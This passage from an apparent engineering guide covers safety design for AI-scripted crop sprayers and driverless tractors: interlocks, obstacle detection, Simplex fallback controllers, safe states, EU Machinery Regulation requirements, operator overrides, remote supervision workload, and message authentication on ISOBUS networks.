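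Pumps take time to respond, so an alarm triggered by every brief mismatch would go off at each zone boundary. A designer might instead trigger the alarm only when the difference stays above 10% for two seconds. The sprayer keeps working during those two seconds, so the safety calculation has to include the delay.

### Interlocks for people, motion and boundaries

An interlock is a list of conditions that must all be true. For our sprayer, the nozzles might open only if:

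- the boom is unfolded
- the ground speed is above 2 km/h
- the position is valid and inside the field boundary
- a driver is in the seat, or the machine is in its autonomous mode with obstacle detection working

Every sensor should be wired so that a broken cable produces the same signal as an unmet safety condition. A seat switch that reads "occupied" when its cable breaks would defeat the interlock without anyone noticing.

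The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires one such interlock, which lets a self-propelled machine with a ride-on driver travel only when the driver is at the controls. Under the regulation, someone must normally restart a machine deliberately after any stop, but a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. Nozzles that closed because the satellite position dropped out for a second could reasonably reopen on their own, but a driverless tractor that stopped for a person should stay stopped until someone confirms that the person has gone.

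A boundary stop has to trigger further from the edge of the operating zone at higher speeds, because the machine needs more room to brake. It should also trigger when the position becomes too uncertain, since a receiver that has lost its correction signal may report a position inside the field after the machine has left it.

### Obstacle detection and ISO 18497-2

A boundary stop keeps the machine in the field but doesn't protect a person who enters the field. ISO 18497-2, part of the automation standard, deals with this risk. According to ISO's final draft of March 2024, its principles apply when a designer uses an obstacle protection system to reduce a significant risk of contact with a person or object. They cover detection, operational limits, warning lights and sounds, monitoring, and faults and failures. They don't cover forestry or work on public roads.

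The annexes on sensor types, warning and hazard zones, and detection performance are informative, which in ISO's terms means they are only guidance. A standard for a specific type of machine takes precedence where one exists. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to work out and justify its own detection distance.

By a rough calculation, our sprayer needs 2.7 seconds and the 6.1 m worked out earlier to stop from 12 km/h. In that time a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 4 m, so the system has to recognise the person at least 10 m ahead, plus a margin. At 20 km/h that distance is 19 m. The boom also reaches 12 m to either side, so a sensor that covers only the strip in front of the tractor would miss someone standing in the path of the boom tip.

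Under the Machinery Regulation, the maker can design an autonomous machine either to work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or to carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. The risk assessment may call for both. An ordinary hedge with a gap for walkers probably wouldn't count as a guard, so most field machines will need detection devices.

The detector also needs checking. Ingibergsson and colleagues tested two simple rules on a stereo camera made for farm machines. One required the image to use at least 10% of the available brightness levels, spread over a wide enough range. For the other, they placed a white board with a black cross in view and required more than 900 measured points where the board should be. These checks detected a fully covered lens but missed partly covered ones. On a sprayer, mud and droplets are more likely to cover part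 of a lens than all of it.

### A simple controller that takes over from a complex one

When an AI controller is suspect, the Simplex architecture lets a simpler controller take over so that the machine can keep working instead of stopping. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Aerospace engineers already use Simplex in flight control, according to *GURU*.

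For tractor steering, the fallback could be pure pursuit, a conventional method that steers toward a point on the path a set distance ahead. In Oksanen's field test, the tractor's average deviation from the path was 12.6 cm with the best trained network and 18.5 cm with pure pursuit, so switching to the fallback would add about 6 cm to the average error.

Deciding when to switch is difficult because the fallback can recover only from certain conditions. Oksanen's tractor took 0.45 seconds to respond to a steering command, and its wheels then needed another 0.75 seconds to make nearly two-thirds of the movement. At 12 km/h, it would travel 4 m in those 1.2 seconds. If it were heading 5° away from its path, it would drift another 35 cm to the side. If the largest tolerable error is 1 m, the system therefore has to switch before the error reaches 65 cm, and earlier if the angle is larger.

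If the monitor hands control back as soon as the error falls below the threshold, the two controllers may keep alternating, which Nesti and colleagues warn can make the machine unstable. One remedy is to set a much lower threshold for switching back than for switching over, which is called hysteresis. Another is to keep the command from jumping at the handover. Oksanen did this by having all eight controllers adjust one shared steering angle, so each controller started from the angle the last one had left.

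Nesti and colleagues also address late responses from neural networks, which may occur because the networks usually run on general-purpose operating systems. They put the network and the safety functions in two isolated parts of the same chip, and the monitor can switch to the safe controller when the network misses a deadline. The design worked on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. Because both parts share a chip, a farm machine would also need a watchdog outside it.

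#### Tests on larger machines

Strict safety standards have kept AI largely out of the control of heavy mobile machines, as Heydari Shahna (2025) notes in *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization*. The closest published test to a tractor is by Heydari Shahna and Mattila (2025), in *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*. Their 6,000 kg wheeled machine uses a neural network to hold the speed of the wheels on each side. A monitor compares the speed error with a threshold:

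threshold(t) = (start − final) × exp(−k × t) + final

The threshold starts wide, because a heavy machine can't reach its target speed at once, and narrows over time. The first time the error reaches the threshold, the system switches from the network to a less precise but more robust controller for the rest of the session, so the two can't alternate. If the error then reaches a second limit, the machine shuts down.

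The network learned from less than 17 minutes of driving (a million samples at 1,000 a second), so it will certainly meet conditions that its data did not include. The fallback covers some of them. Heydari Shahna and Mattila prove that the combined system is stable, but only while the disturbance stays within what the fallback can correct.

One sentence in the paper reverses the switching condition, and code written from it would abandon the network whenever the network was working well. The published algorithm has the condition right. The shutdown works by ceasing to send commands to the motor. This stops the machine only if the motor's own controller sets the speed to zero when commands stop, and some controllers hold the last value they received.

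Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested Simplex on a smaller robot that followed a path. The robot stayed safe in simulation and in physical tests when the researchers deliberately introduced faults. They describe the main drawback of Simplex, which is that the monitor can leave the AI in control only where engineers have proved that the fallback can recover, and a conservative proof makes that region small. Filters that correct each command avoid the handover but can make the output switch rapidly between values (chatter).

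An engineer who buys a finished AI controller has fewer options. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) describes a way to prove that a system will never leave a safe set of conditions, but the method is not intended for ready-made controllers.

#### Why a fallback cannot catch a wrong script

In all of these tests, the monitor could measure the error because it had the path, the target speed or the upright position of the pendulum to compare against. A monitor on a sprayer can compare the spray rate only with the script, so, like the rate controller, it can't detect errors in the script itself.

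Run-time safeguards can also miss a plan that is safe at every moment but can't succeed. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes this point about self-driving cars, whose filters mostly check for immediate dangers such as collisions. Our sprayer's 4,000-litre tank can cover a 25 ha field at 150 L/ha, but at 180 L/ha it runs dry after 22 ha without triggering any safeguard.

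A better design for scripts has a conventional controller apply a base rate that a person has approved, and lets the AI system adjust it only within a fixed band. With a base of 150 L/ha and a band of 10% either way, the faulty weed map could raise the rate to 165 L/ha but not to 180. The band works without any measurement of the right rate, provided that the base rate is sound. However, it also blocks large corrections that would have been right.

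Adding safeguards can make a system less safe. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) tested two on simulated trains: a shield that blocks unsafe actions and a checker that looks for evidence of each signal the AI detects. When the checker applied to every signal, only about 63% of runs were safe, with or without the shield. When the researchers exempted stop signals so that the checker could not reject a genuine one, the figure rose to 80% in one set-up and 100% in the other. Safeguards on farm machines should likewise be unable to cancel a stop.

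### Choosing a safe state for each function

One safe state for the whole machine is rarely enough. The table gives reasonable starting points, which the hazard analysis for a particular machine may change.

| Function | Safe state after a fault | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spray nozzles | Close | The driver can treat a missed strip later but can't recover spray from a stream |
| Metering of pesticide granules or coated seed | Stop metering | Spilled product can poison wildlife |
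| Metering of uncoated seed | Hold the last value for a few seconds, then return to a default rate | A wrong rate costs a little yield, while a bare strip costs all of it |
| Lift and boom height | Hold position | A falling implement can crush someone |
| Power take-off | Disengage | A turning shaft can catch clothing |
| Travel without a driver | Stop, under control | Nobody is there to steer |
| Travel with a driver | Cancel the implement's request and return control to the driver | The driver can judge whether to stop |

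Holding the last value is safe only if that value was correct and is still right for the machine's current location. A sprayer that holds 150 L/ha as it crosses into a zone marked zero will spray ground that should not be sprayed.

The nozzles also have to close before the tractor slows down. Suppose the tractor stops while the nozzles stay open at their minimum total flow of 48 L/min. If the spray lands on a strip 0.5 m deep under the 24 m boom, it covers 12 m². In one second, that strip receives 0.8 litres, or 667 L/ha, which is more than four times the target.

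Stopping can be dangerous. Hard braking on a wet downhill slope may let a full trailed sprayer push the tractor sideways. Shutting off the engine can disable the power steering while the machine is still rolling, and the Machinery Regulation requires that the driver be able to steer until it stops. A machine on a level crossing or beside burning stubble should keep moving slowly to a safer place before it stops, provided its steering and brakes still work.

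Needless stops are also a problem, because an operator whose tractor stops for every tall weed will be tempted to tape over the sensor. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* also measured how far the trains travelled, since a train that never moves is safe but does not do its job.

### Losing the internet or losing the controller

A machine can finish a field after losing its internet connection if the script is already in the cab, because the Task Controller then has all the data required for the job. The machine should reject any partly downloaded update and keep the version someone approved.

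Many tractors receive their satellite corrections over the same mobile connection, and without them the position error can grow from a few centimetres to a metre or more. If the corrections are lost, the sprayer should widen its margins along streams and boundaries or stop spraying there. The connection may also link a driverless machine to its supervisor, and losing that link is more serious than losing the recommendation server.

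If the implement stops receiving messages from the controller, it cannot determine whether its current target still applies. It has to detect this loss by monitoring the regular status message. The absence of a new target value is not a reliable sign, because the rate may stay the same for a whole pass.

How much harm a fault can do before the machine responds depends on three quantities:

distance = speed × time

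area = boom width × distance

volume = flow × time

At 12 km/h, or 3.33 m/s, with a flow of 72 L/min, or 1.2 L/s, the results are as follows.

| Delay | Distance | Area | Spray applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s, the recommended interval for checking for a stop message | 0.33 m | 8 m² | 0.12 L |
| 2 s, an assumed undetected fault | 6.7 m | 160 m² | 2.4 L |
| 6 s, the Task Controller timeout | 20 m | 480 m² | 7.2 L |

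Seven litres does little harm on a crop that needed spraying anyway. But if the messages stop just before the sprayer reaches a 10 m unsprayed buffer strip, the boom will cross the strip and be over the stream before the six seconds are up.

It is better to work backwards from the acceptable distance. If the nozzles must close within 3 m of the last good message, the sprayer has 0.9 seconds. Allowing 0.3 seconds for the valves to close leaves 0.6 seconds to detect the fault. An "alive" message every 0.2 seconds would let the sprayer act after three misses. The standard status message comes only every two seconds, so the designer would have to add a faster one. Five messages a second would use about 0.3% of the bus's capacity.

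The European Union has a similar rule for remote-controlled machines, which must stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The regulation doesn't set that time, so the manufacturer has to justify the one it chooses.

### What Annex III of the Machinery Regulation requires

Annex III lists the regulation's safety requirements, three of which directly concern these safeguards. These requirements apply to the sprayer, but the tractor that pulls it comes under separate legislation.

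Under Section 1.2.1, faults in the control system's hardware or logic, and errors in its logic, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The machine's parameters must not change in an uncontrolled way where this could be hazardous. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operator may change settings in a way that creates a hazard.

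A script changes parameters all day, so the designer has to separate the values it may change from those it may not. On an ISOBUS sprayer, the script can be allowed to set the target rate, but it should not be able to set the maximum rate or the speed cap. A clamp then keeps every change within limits that the script cannot change.

It is less clear whether spraying 180 L/ha instead of 150 counts as "hazardous" when it injures nobody. The regulation protects the environment only "where applicable". But it requires makers of pesticide sprayers to assess the risk of unintentionally exposing the environment to pesticide, so a cautious designer would protect the spray limits the same way as the speed cap.

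Section 1.2.6 covers what happens when power or a network connection is lost, fluctuates or returns. If the voltage dips as the engine starts, the sprayer's controller may reboot, but it must not open the nozzles while doing so. When messages return after a gap, the machine must not start unexpectedly, and any stop command given before the gap must still take effect. Protective devices must keep working or give a stop command, so an obstacle detector that loses its connection should stop a driverless machine.

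Section 2.4.3 requires that the operator can easily and accurately control and monitor the spraying, and stop it immediately, from the operating position. Automatic closing alone does not satisfy this, because the operator also needs a control. The regulation doesn't define "immediately" in seconds, but a stop button that only sends a message over the implement bus is a weak design. If the bus has failed, the message won't arrive, and the nozzles may stay open until the six-second timeout. A switch wired directly to the boom's shut-off valve avoids this.

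Closing the valve may not be enough, because liquid left in the boom can keep dripping. Section 2.4.5.4 requires the design to prevent such losses. A small check valve at each nozzle does this by closing when the pressure drops.

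## Operator override and remote supervision

An override is an operator action that takes precedence over an automatic command. Examples include using the switch wired directly to the boom's shut-off valve, braking against a speed request, and setting a rate by hand when the script's rate looks wrong. How much these controls protect depends on whether a person notices the fault in time and what the machine does after that person releases the control.

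### What an override needs

The European Union's Machinery Regulation sets detailed rules for emergency stops, and they make a good model for other overrides:

- The stop takes precedence over start controls and over whichever operating mode the operator has selected.
- It works at all times and in every mode.
- The operator can see the control and reach it quickly. A stop button two menus deep on a touchscreen fails this test.
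- The stop command stays in force until someone deliberately releases the device.
- Releasing the device only permits a restart and does not cause one.

The emergency stop must also shut down connected equipment if leaving it running would be dangerous. Under the regulation, the emergency stop is a backup, so a manufacturer can't fit one in place of a guard or an obstacle detector.

These rules don't apply to the machine's travel, presumably because a driver needs to brake gradually. Instead, a self-propelled machine must have a main control for slowing and stopping and, where safety requires it, a fully independent emergency control.

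People may fail to use an override even after being told about it. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a test of 32 people in a car simulator. When the car braked for no reason, 25 failed to override it with the accelerator, although 16 of the 32 had received the kind of information a car manual gives. Tractors are slower, but the result suggests that an override should be the action people take by instinct, such as braking when the machine speeds up.

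### A computer-controlled tractor from the 1970s

*Vehicle operation control system*, a US patent filed in January 1975, describes a tractor on which an Intel 8080 microprocessor controls the implement. The user plugs a memory chip containing the program into the control panel, much as a farmer now loads a script from a USB stick.

The driver can speed up or slow down the implement while the computer continues the job, using a lever that moves a variable resistor between the computer and the implement's motor. A separate switch bypasses the computer and gives the lever full control. Designers of rate controllers still have to choose whether an override adjusts the automatic command or replaces it.

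Another of the patent's stated aims is to restore computer control after an override. The patent doesn't explain what ends the override or whether the driver has to confirm the handover, both of which a modern design has to specify.

### Braking during a TIM session

Suppose a trailed sprayer has requested 15 km/h, the highest speed the tractor accepts, and the driver brakes for a soft patch. Braking normally ends the Tractor Implement Management (TIM) session, so the tractor slows down. But the sprayer is still running the script and must now operate at a speed it doesn't control.

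At 150 L/ha, the required flow falls to the nozzles' minimum of 48 L/min when the speed drops to 8 km/h. If the tractor slows further and the controller holds that minimum, the rate rises. At 6 km/h it would be

48 × 600 / (6 × 24) = 200 L/ha

and at 4 km/h it would be 300 L/ha. The driver's perfectly sensible braking would then cause an overdose, so the sprayer should close its nozzles once it can no longer hold the target rate.

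When the driver releases the brake, the tractor must not accelerate back to 15 km/h. The sprayer may still be sending its old request, and the tractor must reject it until the driver switches TIM back on. The sprayer should then calculate a new request from the current speed and flow.

Automatic functions that depend on each other need to end together. For example, a baler's automatic tailgate opening relies on the tractor standing still. If the driver takes over speed control at that point, the baler should not start its next automatic step until the driver restarts the sequence.

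### Changing the rate during a Task Controller job

Suppose the driver sees 180 L/ha on the display, remembers that this field usually gets 150, and sets that rate by hand. The script is still loaded, and the Task Controller will send another target at the next zone. The result depends on how the developer programmed the override. The table shows three possibilities for a pass through four zones, one of which is an unsprayed strip beside a stream.

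| | Zone 1 | Zone 2 | Stream strip | Zone 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script, in L/ha | 180 | 144 | 0 | 180 |
| Override ends at the next zone | 150 | 144 | 0 | 180 |
| Override fixes the rate until release | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Override scales the whole script | 150 | 120 | 0 | 150 |

An override that ends at the next zone may last only seconds. At 12 km/h, the sprayer crosses a 40 m zone in 12 seconds, and the faulty script then resumes control without any action by the driver.

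A fixed rate set by the operator stays in force, but it also overrides the zero rate that the script set beside the stream. Scaling the script's rates keeps that zero, and it corrects this script exactly if the weed map has inflated every rate by 20%. If only the first zone's rate was too high, however, scaling would underdose the others.

A reasonable default is to hold the manual rate until the driver releases it, while zero zones and the boundary interlock still close the nozzles. The display should show that the rate is manual and what rate the script would apply.

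When the driver returns to automatic control, the script should resume from the machine's current position. It won't go back to correct the strips sprayed at the manual rate. The as-applied record therefore has to mark those strips, or the recommendation software will attribute the results of the driver's decision to the script.

When the driver switches the boom off, the job usually stays open on the display. If the driver then refills the tank and switches the boom back on, the sprayer will apply whatever rate the script gives for that spot. The driver should be able to see this rate before pressing the switch.

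### How well drivers notice faults

All of this assumes that the driver notices something wrong. In *Impact of Automation on Drivers' Performance in Agricultural Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Bashiri and Mann (2015) tested 30 students who had driven tractors for 7.7 years on average. The students sat in a real tractor cab surrounded by screens and operated a simulated air seeder, which plants seed and fertiliser together.

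Settings such as seed rate, fan speed and working depth drifted out of range at random times, and the students had to correct them. Each student drove five 12-minute blocks with different amounts of help from the computer. Half of the students steered by hand, and the others used automatic steering.

| What the computer did | Average reaction time | Errors per driver |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.04 s | 0.63 |
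| Highlighted the fault | 2.25 s | 1.30 |
| Named the fault | 1.58 s | 1.13 |
| Suggested the correction | 1.46 s | 1.10 |
| Made the correction and reported it | 0.66 s | 0.03 |

The time in the last row is the simulator's own delay, since the driver had nothing to do.

In Bashiri and Mann's study, full automation improved performance. Drivers also reacted faster when the computer named the fault or suggested a correction, but they made more errors with each of the three kinds of partial automation than with no help. Bashiri and Mann still conclude that automation improved performance. They attribute the extra errors mainly to differences between individuals, which is a weak explanation because every driver tried all five modes.

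The drivers made 126 errors. In 62 cases they missed an adjustment or made one at the wrong time, and in 58 they turned a setting the wrong way. Only six involved the wrong setting. A driver who correctly senses that the spray rate is wrong may therefore still make it worse by turning the setting the wrong way, an error that an off switch rules out.

The study doesn't give a detection rate, because it combines missed faults with badly timed adjustments and doesn't report how many faults appeared. The drivers didn't have to catch the computer making a bad correction, the skill that someone supervising an AI-generated script needs most. The sessions were also far shorter than a working day in the field.

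In *An automated on-the-go unloading system reduces harvest operator stress*, Burgers, Kamarei and colleagues (2024) found that operators were less stressed when a system automated the transfer of grain between moving machines. But a less stressed driver may not be watching the spray rate. The Machinery Regulation directs designers to avoid monitoring that requires long concentration, so the display should draw attention to an unusual rate instead of relying on the driver to keep checking.

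### What a remote supervisor may do

A driverless machine has nobody in the cab to brake. The Machinery Regulation gives this role to a supervisor, who watches from a distance but not permanently. The regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to the farm-machinery industry association CEMA. Section 3.2.4 of Annex III sets the limits, which would apply to a self-propelled, driverless version of our sprayer.

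The remote link may allow the supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and safe state. It may allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are working. The link must also give the supervisor a complete and accurate view and alert them to danger. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

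Read literally, the condition that the supervisor can see the machine also applies to stopping it. A supervisor whose video failed would then be unable to send a stop command when one might be most needed. Another section of the annex requires that nothing impede stopping. A designer can satisfy both requirements by having the machine stop itself as soon as it loses the video link or a protective device.

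Starting a machine remotely needs more care than stopping it. Before starting the machine, the supervisor must be able to check that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. For mobile machinery, the annex allows the fallback of a warning signal that gives people time to get clear only when the machine is reversing. A forward-facing camera would miss a mechanic kneeling behind the boom, so the supervisor needs a view of the whole machine.

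The supervisor's location also affects what they can see and how quickly they can respond. Ezeagba (2025), in *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, describes four possible locations. A supervisor driving another machine in the same field can respond quickly, but a problem with the autonomous machine may also stop the one being driven. Someone at the edge of the field can mix chemicals for the next tank and still reach the sprayer soon. A supervisor in the farm office can do other work but takes longer to respond, and one who is off-site may be even further away. Supervisors in the office or off-site will normally need cameras to see the machine.

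### Sending a new script to a machine at work

Suppose the supervisor notices the 180 L/ha and wants to send a corrected script. Section 3.2.4 seems to forbid sending it through the supervisory link, because the regulation defines the link as one for "limited orders" and a new spray rate doesn't stop, start or move the machine. Allowing scripts through the link would also let someone change the work without being at the machine to check the tank or the nozzles.

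The argument for allowing it starts from a different section, which lets a machine in automatic mode change its operating conditions without anyone intervening, provided this creates no hazard. It would be odd if a sprayer could choose a new rate using its own camera but couldn't receive one that a person had approved. The limits in Section 3.2.4 also apply to the supervisory function, and a script could arrive through separate farm-management software.

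The second argument is persuasive for a separate channel but weaker for the supervisory link itself, because the word "only" leaves little room for extra commands. An inspector might also not accept that a button in the supervisor's app is a separate channel.

The cautious solution is to stop the sprayer, send the new file through the job-management software, and repeat the checks and human approval that any script needs before loading. The supervisor then uses the remote link only to restart the machine. This takes a few minutes, but the sprayer covers 0.48 ha a minute, so running the faulty script for ten more minutes at 180 L/ha would put 144 litres too much on the field.

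### Can supervision be the main safeguard?

Marea de Koning, a researcher at Tampere University, studies the safety of heavy off-road machines. She and her colleagues published work on the subject in *Safety Science* in 2024. According to the university's account of that work, relying on human intervention is impractical for autonomous machinery.

Suppose a person is walking at 1.5 m/s towards a sprayer travelling at 12 km/h. The video reaches the remote supervisor half a second late, the supervisor takes 2.5 seconds to respond, and the stop command takes another half second to arrive. The sprayer travels 11.7 m before it receives the command and another 6.1 m before it stops. The person covers about 9 m in the same time. The supervisor would therefore have to be looking at the screen and spot the person 27 m ahead, compared with 10 m for a detector on the machine.

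KAN, a German body for workplace safety and standards, says in *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025) that technical measures should come before organisational ones such as supervision. It warns that the danger zones of these machines are generally open to the public and that today's assistance systems aren't reliable enough at detecting people. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on a supervisor to make up for the weaknesses of an ordinary driver-assistance camera.

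An interlock handles only the hazards that someone anticipated. A human supervisor may notice others, such as smoke from a bearing or a village fête downwind in the next field. Ezeagba cites earlier research in which including a human supervisor improved a system's reliability and performance. The review *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* also found that automatic detection of targets such as fruit performed poorly when leaves hid them or the light changed, although newer systems may do better.

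Human supervisors also miss faults. *A Multi-Robot Sense-Act Approach to Lead to a Proper Acting* describes a test of robot tractors in which the operator hadn't noticed that the spraying was delayed, even though he was supervising it. This example involves only one operator on one job.

*Technical design requirements of a safety reasoning module for run-time risk reduction*, by de Koning, Tatiana Minav and Reza Ghabcheloo, describes a human supervisor who intervenes only when particular events occur. Software and sensors would work continuously to reduce risk. According to Tampere University, the module is still a concept and has yet to be built and tested.

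The disagreement is largely about how much time a supervisor has to respond. A supervisor can't react fast enough to save someone who steps out ten metres ahead, so the obstacle detector must handle that case. There are usually minutes to act on a strange smell, an unfamiliar crowd or a rate that makes no sense for the field, and people are useful there because they can respond to problems nobody anticipated. For each fault, a hazard analysis can compare the time before harm with the time a person needs to notice, understand and respond.

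### Alarms that reach a busy supervisor

Remote supervisors will often be doing something else at the same time. In *Perception of bimodal warning cues during remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines*, Ezeagba, Glazebrook and Mann (2025) had 25 people search the internet for answers to farming questions while a simulated sprayer ran on a second screen. When a fault occurred, a visual alert appeared with either a sound or a vibration on the wrist, and participants pressed a button to show they had noticed.

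With the visual alert and vibration, participants took about 2.5 seconds on average to respond, whether the cab was quiet or filled with recorded combine noise. With sound, they were slower in the quiet cab, but the difference wasn't significant in the noisy one. This is surprising, because vibration should have its biggest advantage when noise can mask the sound.

In later tests in Ezeagba's thesis, however, people without farming experience responded faster to a visual alert with sound than to one with vibration. When she tested single signals, visual warnings worked best and vibration worst. The safest conclusion is to combine a visual alert with a second signal and let the intended users try both sound and vibration. The measured times cover only noticing the alert, so a supervisor who has to work out what is wrong will take longer.

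The threshold for alerting the operator matters as much as the signal. The system in *A Multi-Robot Sense-Act Approach* could detect such small errors that reporting them all would have produced a huge number of alarms, so the researchers set it to alert the operator only when the tractor strayed 0.3 m from its path, a valve responded one second late or the speed was off by 1 km/h. A one-second delay, or 3.3 m of travel, is tolerable in the middle of a field but not at the edge of a stream, so a sprayer could use a tighter threshold near sensitive places.

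### Supervising several machines

The economic case for driverless machines often depends on one person supervising several. *Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots* (Maritan, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues, 2023) reports that crop robots can cost more than conventional farming where the law requires constant on-site supervision, so rules such as California's on driverless tractors affect whether the machines are profitable. The paper also reports that closer supervision can raise profits when a robot needs frequent help.

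A rough calculation shows how quickly the workload grows. Let each machine raise three alarms an hour, each taking four minutes to resolve. The supervisor's load is

load = machines × alarms per hour × minutes per alarm / 60

If alarms arrive at random and the time to resolve them varies widely, queueing theory gives an average wait of

wait = minutes per alarm × load / (1 − load)

| Machines | Load | Average wait before the supervisor responds |
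|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 2.7 minutes |
| 3 | 60% | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 80% | 16 minutes |
| 5 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The real waits would be somewhat shorter, because a stopped machine raises no new alarms. But the supervisor of four machines has 12 minutes free in every hour and still responds a quarter of an hour late on average. Halving needless alarms would help a great deal. At 1.5 alarms an hour each, four machines would produce the same load as two do in the table.

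A machine that needs help must go to its safe state before it joins the queue, because a sprayer that kept working during a 16-minute wait would cover nearly 8 ha.

A supervisor watching several machines on one screen may stop the wrong one. The Machinery Regulation requires each remote control unit to identify the machine it operates and to affect only that machine. A separate button that stops the whole fleet would be useful when there is no time to pick out the right machine.

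### Supervising over a weak connection

If the machine may not operate while the supervisory function is inactive, it presumably must stop when it loses the link to its supervisor, even if the whole script is stored on board. On a farm with poor mobile coverage, whether the machine is usable then depends on how long the link can be down before the machine stops.

If the signal drops out for three seconds at a time, 20 times an hour, a sprayer with a two-second timeout would stop 20 times an hour. At four minutes per restart, the supervisor would need 80 minutes to restart it after one hour's stops. A five-second timeout would avoid all these stops, but the sprayer would travel up to 16.7 m without a signal before it began to stop. That is acceptable only if its obstacle detector and boundary stop work without the link. The regulation requires the machine to perform its safety functions by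 itself in any case.

An image that updates only every ten seconds can't replace a live view, because the sprayer moves 33 m between images. That is hard to reconcile with the requirement for a complete and accurate view. Where coverage is this poor, the farmer could install a local radio link or supervise from the edge of the field. The designer can also make a minimum signal strength part of the operational design domain (ODD), so the machine won't start in a field where it can't keep the connection.

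Delayed commands are also dangerous. If a supervisor presses "start" during a dropout and then walks over to the sprayer to see why nothing happened, the command could arrive while they are standing beside the boom. A start command should therefore expire within a second or two, but a stop command should take effect however late it arrives.

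## Authenticating commands and logging what they did

An expiry time protects against a start command that arrives late, but not against one sent by an unauthorized person, so the machine must also check who sent a command and whether anyone changed it on the way. If something goes wrong despite these checks, people need a record of what the machine did and why.

### Why a CAN message doesn't prove who sent it

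CAN dates from 1983, when cyber attacks were not a concern, according to *Automated Fuzzing of Automotive Control Units* (2021). The sender fills in its own address in each message, and nothing checks that the address is correct. Each message has a checksum, but as *Cyberattacks and Countermeasures For In-Vehicle Networks* (2020) points out, this detects transmission errors and doesn't authenticate the message, so a forged message can have a valid checksum.

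ISOBUS has the same weakness. Oksanen describes it as a design for closed networks in which every device trusts every other, and the main protection is that a stranger can't reach the connectors. Mobile connections in cab displays have weakened that protection.

Cars have the same problem, and the usual remedy is a message authentication code, a short tag that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. A receiver with the same key repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. The US road-safety regulator recommends these codes for cars, according to *Cumulative Message Authentication Codes for Resource-Constrained IoT Networks* (2020).

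ISOBUS messages have hardly any room for an authentication tag. The command that sets our sprayer to 150 L/ha fills all eight data bytes. Some car designs save space by using 18 bits of the identifier for a counter that exposes repeated messages. ISOBUS already uses all 29 identifier bits, so both the tag and the counter would need a second message.

Shortening the tag saves space but makes it easier to guess. A two-byte tag has 65,536 possible values, and an attacker could try them all in 36 seconds on a bus that carries 1,800 messages a second. Trying every four-byte value would take about four weeks. A receiver should therefore also stop accepting commands after a few wrong tags.

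Even a good solution would spread slowly because, as Oksanen notes, a tractor or implement easily lasts 20 years and farms mix old and new equipment. For now, a designer has to concentrate on the points where commands enter the machine.

### Signed scripts, device certificates and gateways

A digital signature protects a script between the server and the cab. It works as follows:

1. The server calculates a hash of the file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one digit.
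2. It combines the hash with a private key, which only the server holds, to produce the signature.
3. The cab computer calculates the hash of the file it received and checks the signature with the matching public key.
4. If the check fails, the cab computer rejects the file.

If someone changes a value in the signed file from 150 to 180 in transit, the signature check fails. The file should also name the machine and the field, and give an expiry date. Without an expiry date, last year's script would still pass. The person who approves the script should add a second signature with their own key. Otherwise, the server could release a script that nobody had approved.

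Certificates do a similar job for devices. In TIM, for example, the tractor and implement check each other's certificates before the implement may control anything. This keeps out unknown devices, but a genuine baler with faulty software would still pass.

A signature on a script no longer protects the rates once the cab computer has read the file, because the Task Controller then sends them as ordinary unsigned messages. A protected gateway between the internet-connected computer and the implement bus can limit the damage if someone takes over that computer. The gateway passes only listed message types and blocks any value outside its stored limits. The filter Motalab built for the Patriot sprayer restricted message types in this way.

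Faster networks will need the same separation. Oksanen's proposal to move some ISOBUS traffic to Ethernet would speed up the transfer of prescription files, but it adds no encryption. He recommends having no internet gateway on that part of the machine's network.

**A correctly signed script can still be wrong.** The signature proves that the file came from the server and that nobody has changed it since. But the server will also sign a script containing the 180 L/ha rate from the faulty weed map, so the rate still needs its own checks.

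### Weaknesses on farms

Many farms have weak cybersecurity. *Investigating The Implications of Cyberattacks Against Precision Agricultural Equipment* (Freyhof, Grispos and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of six Finnish dairy farms that found home-grade network equipment, limited firewalls and devices still on their default settings. It also cites an Illinois survey in which only 10% of respondents had attended formal cybersecurity training.

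Information from manufacturers can be hard to find too. In *Cybersecurity Pathways Towards CE-Certified Autonomous Forestry Machines*, Mohamad, Avula and colleagues (2024) looked at the websites of commercial forestry robots and found nothing relevant about safety or cybersecurity. The robots may still have been secure, but a buyer could not have judged them from those websites.

Freyhof and colleagues also calculated what tampering could cost the farmer of an imaginary 100-acre corn field in Nebraska. The field needed 11,069 lb of nitrogen fertiliser during the season, at a different rate for each acre. In one scenario, an attacker raised the rate on some acres and lowered it on others. The total rose by only 24 lb, or 0.2%, but the yield fell by 1,740 bushels, or 10%, and the farmer lost about $13,000 in profit.

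The study calculates yields from a formula and assumes that the attack succeeds, so it doesn't estimate how likely such an attack is. But it shows that a farmer who compares only the total fertiliser used with the planned total could miss a serious error, so the log has to record the rate applied at each place.

### Protection against corruption under Annex III

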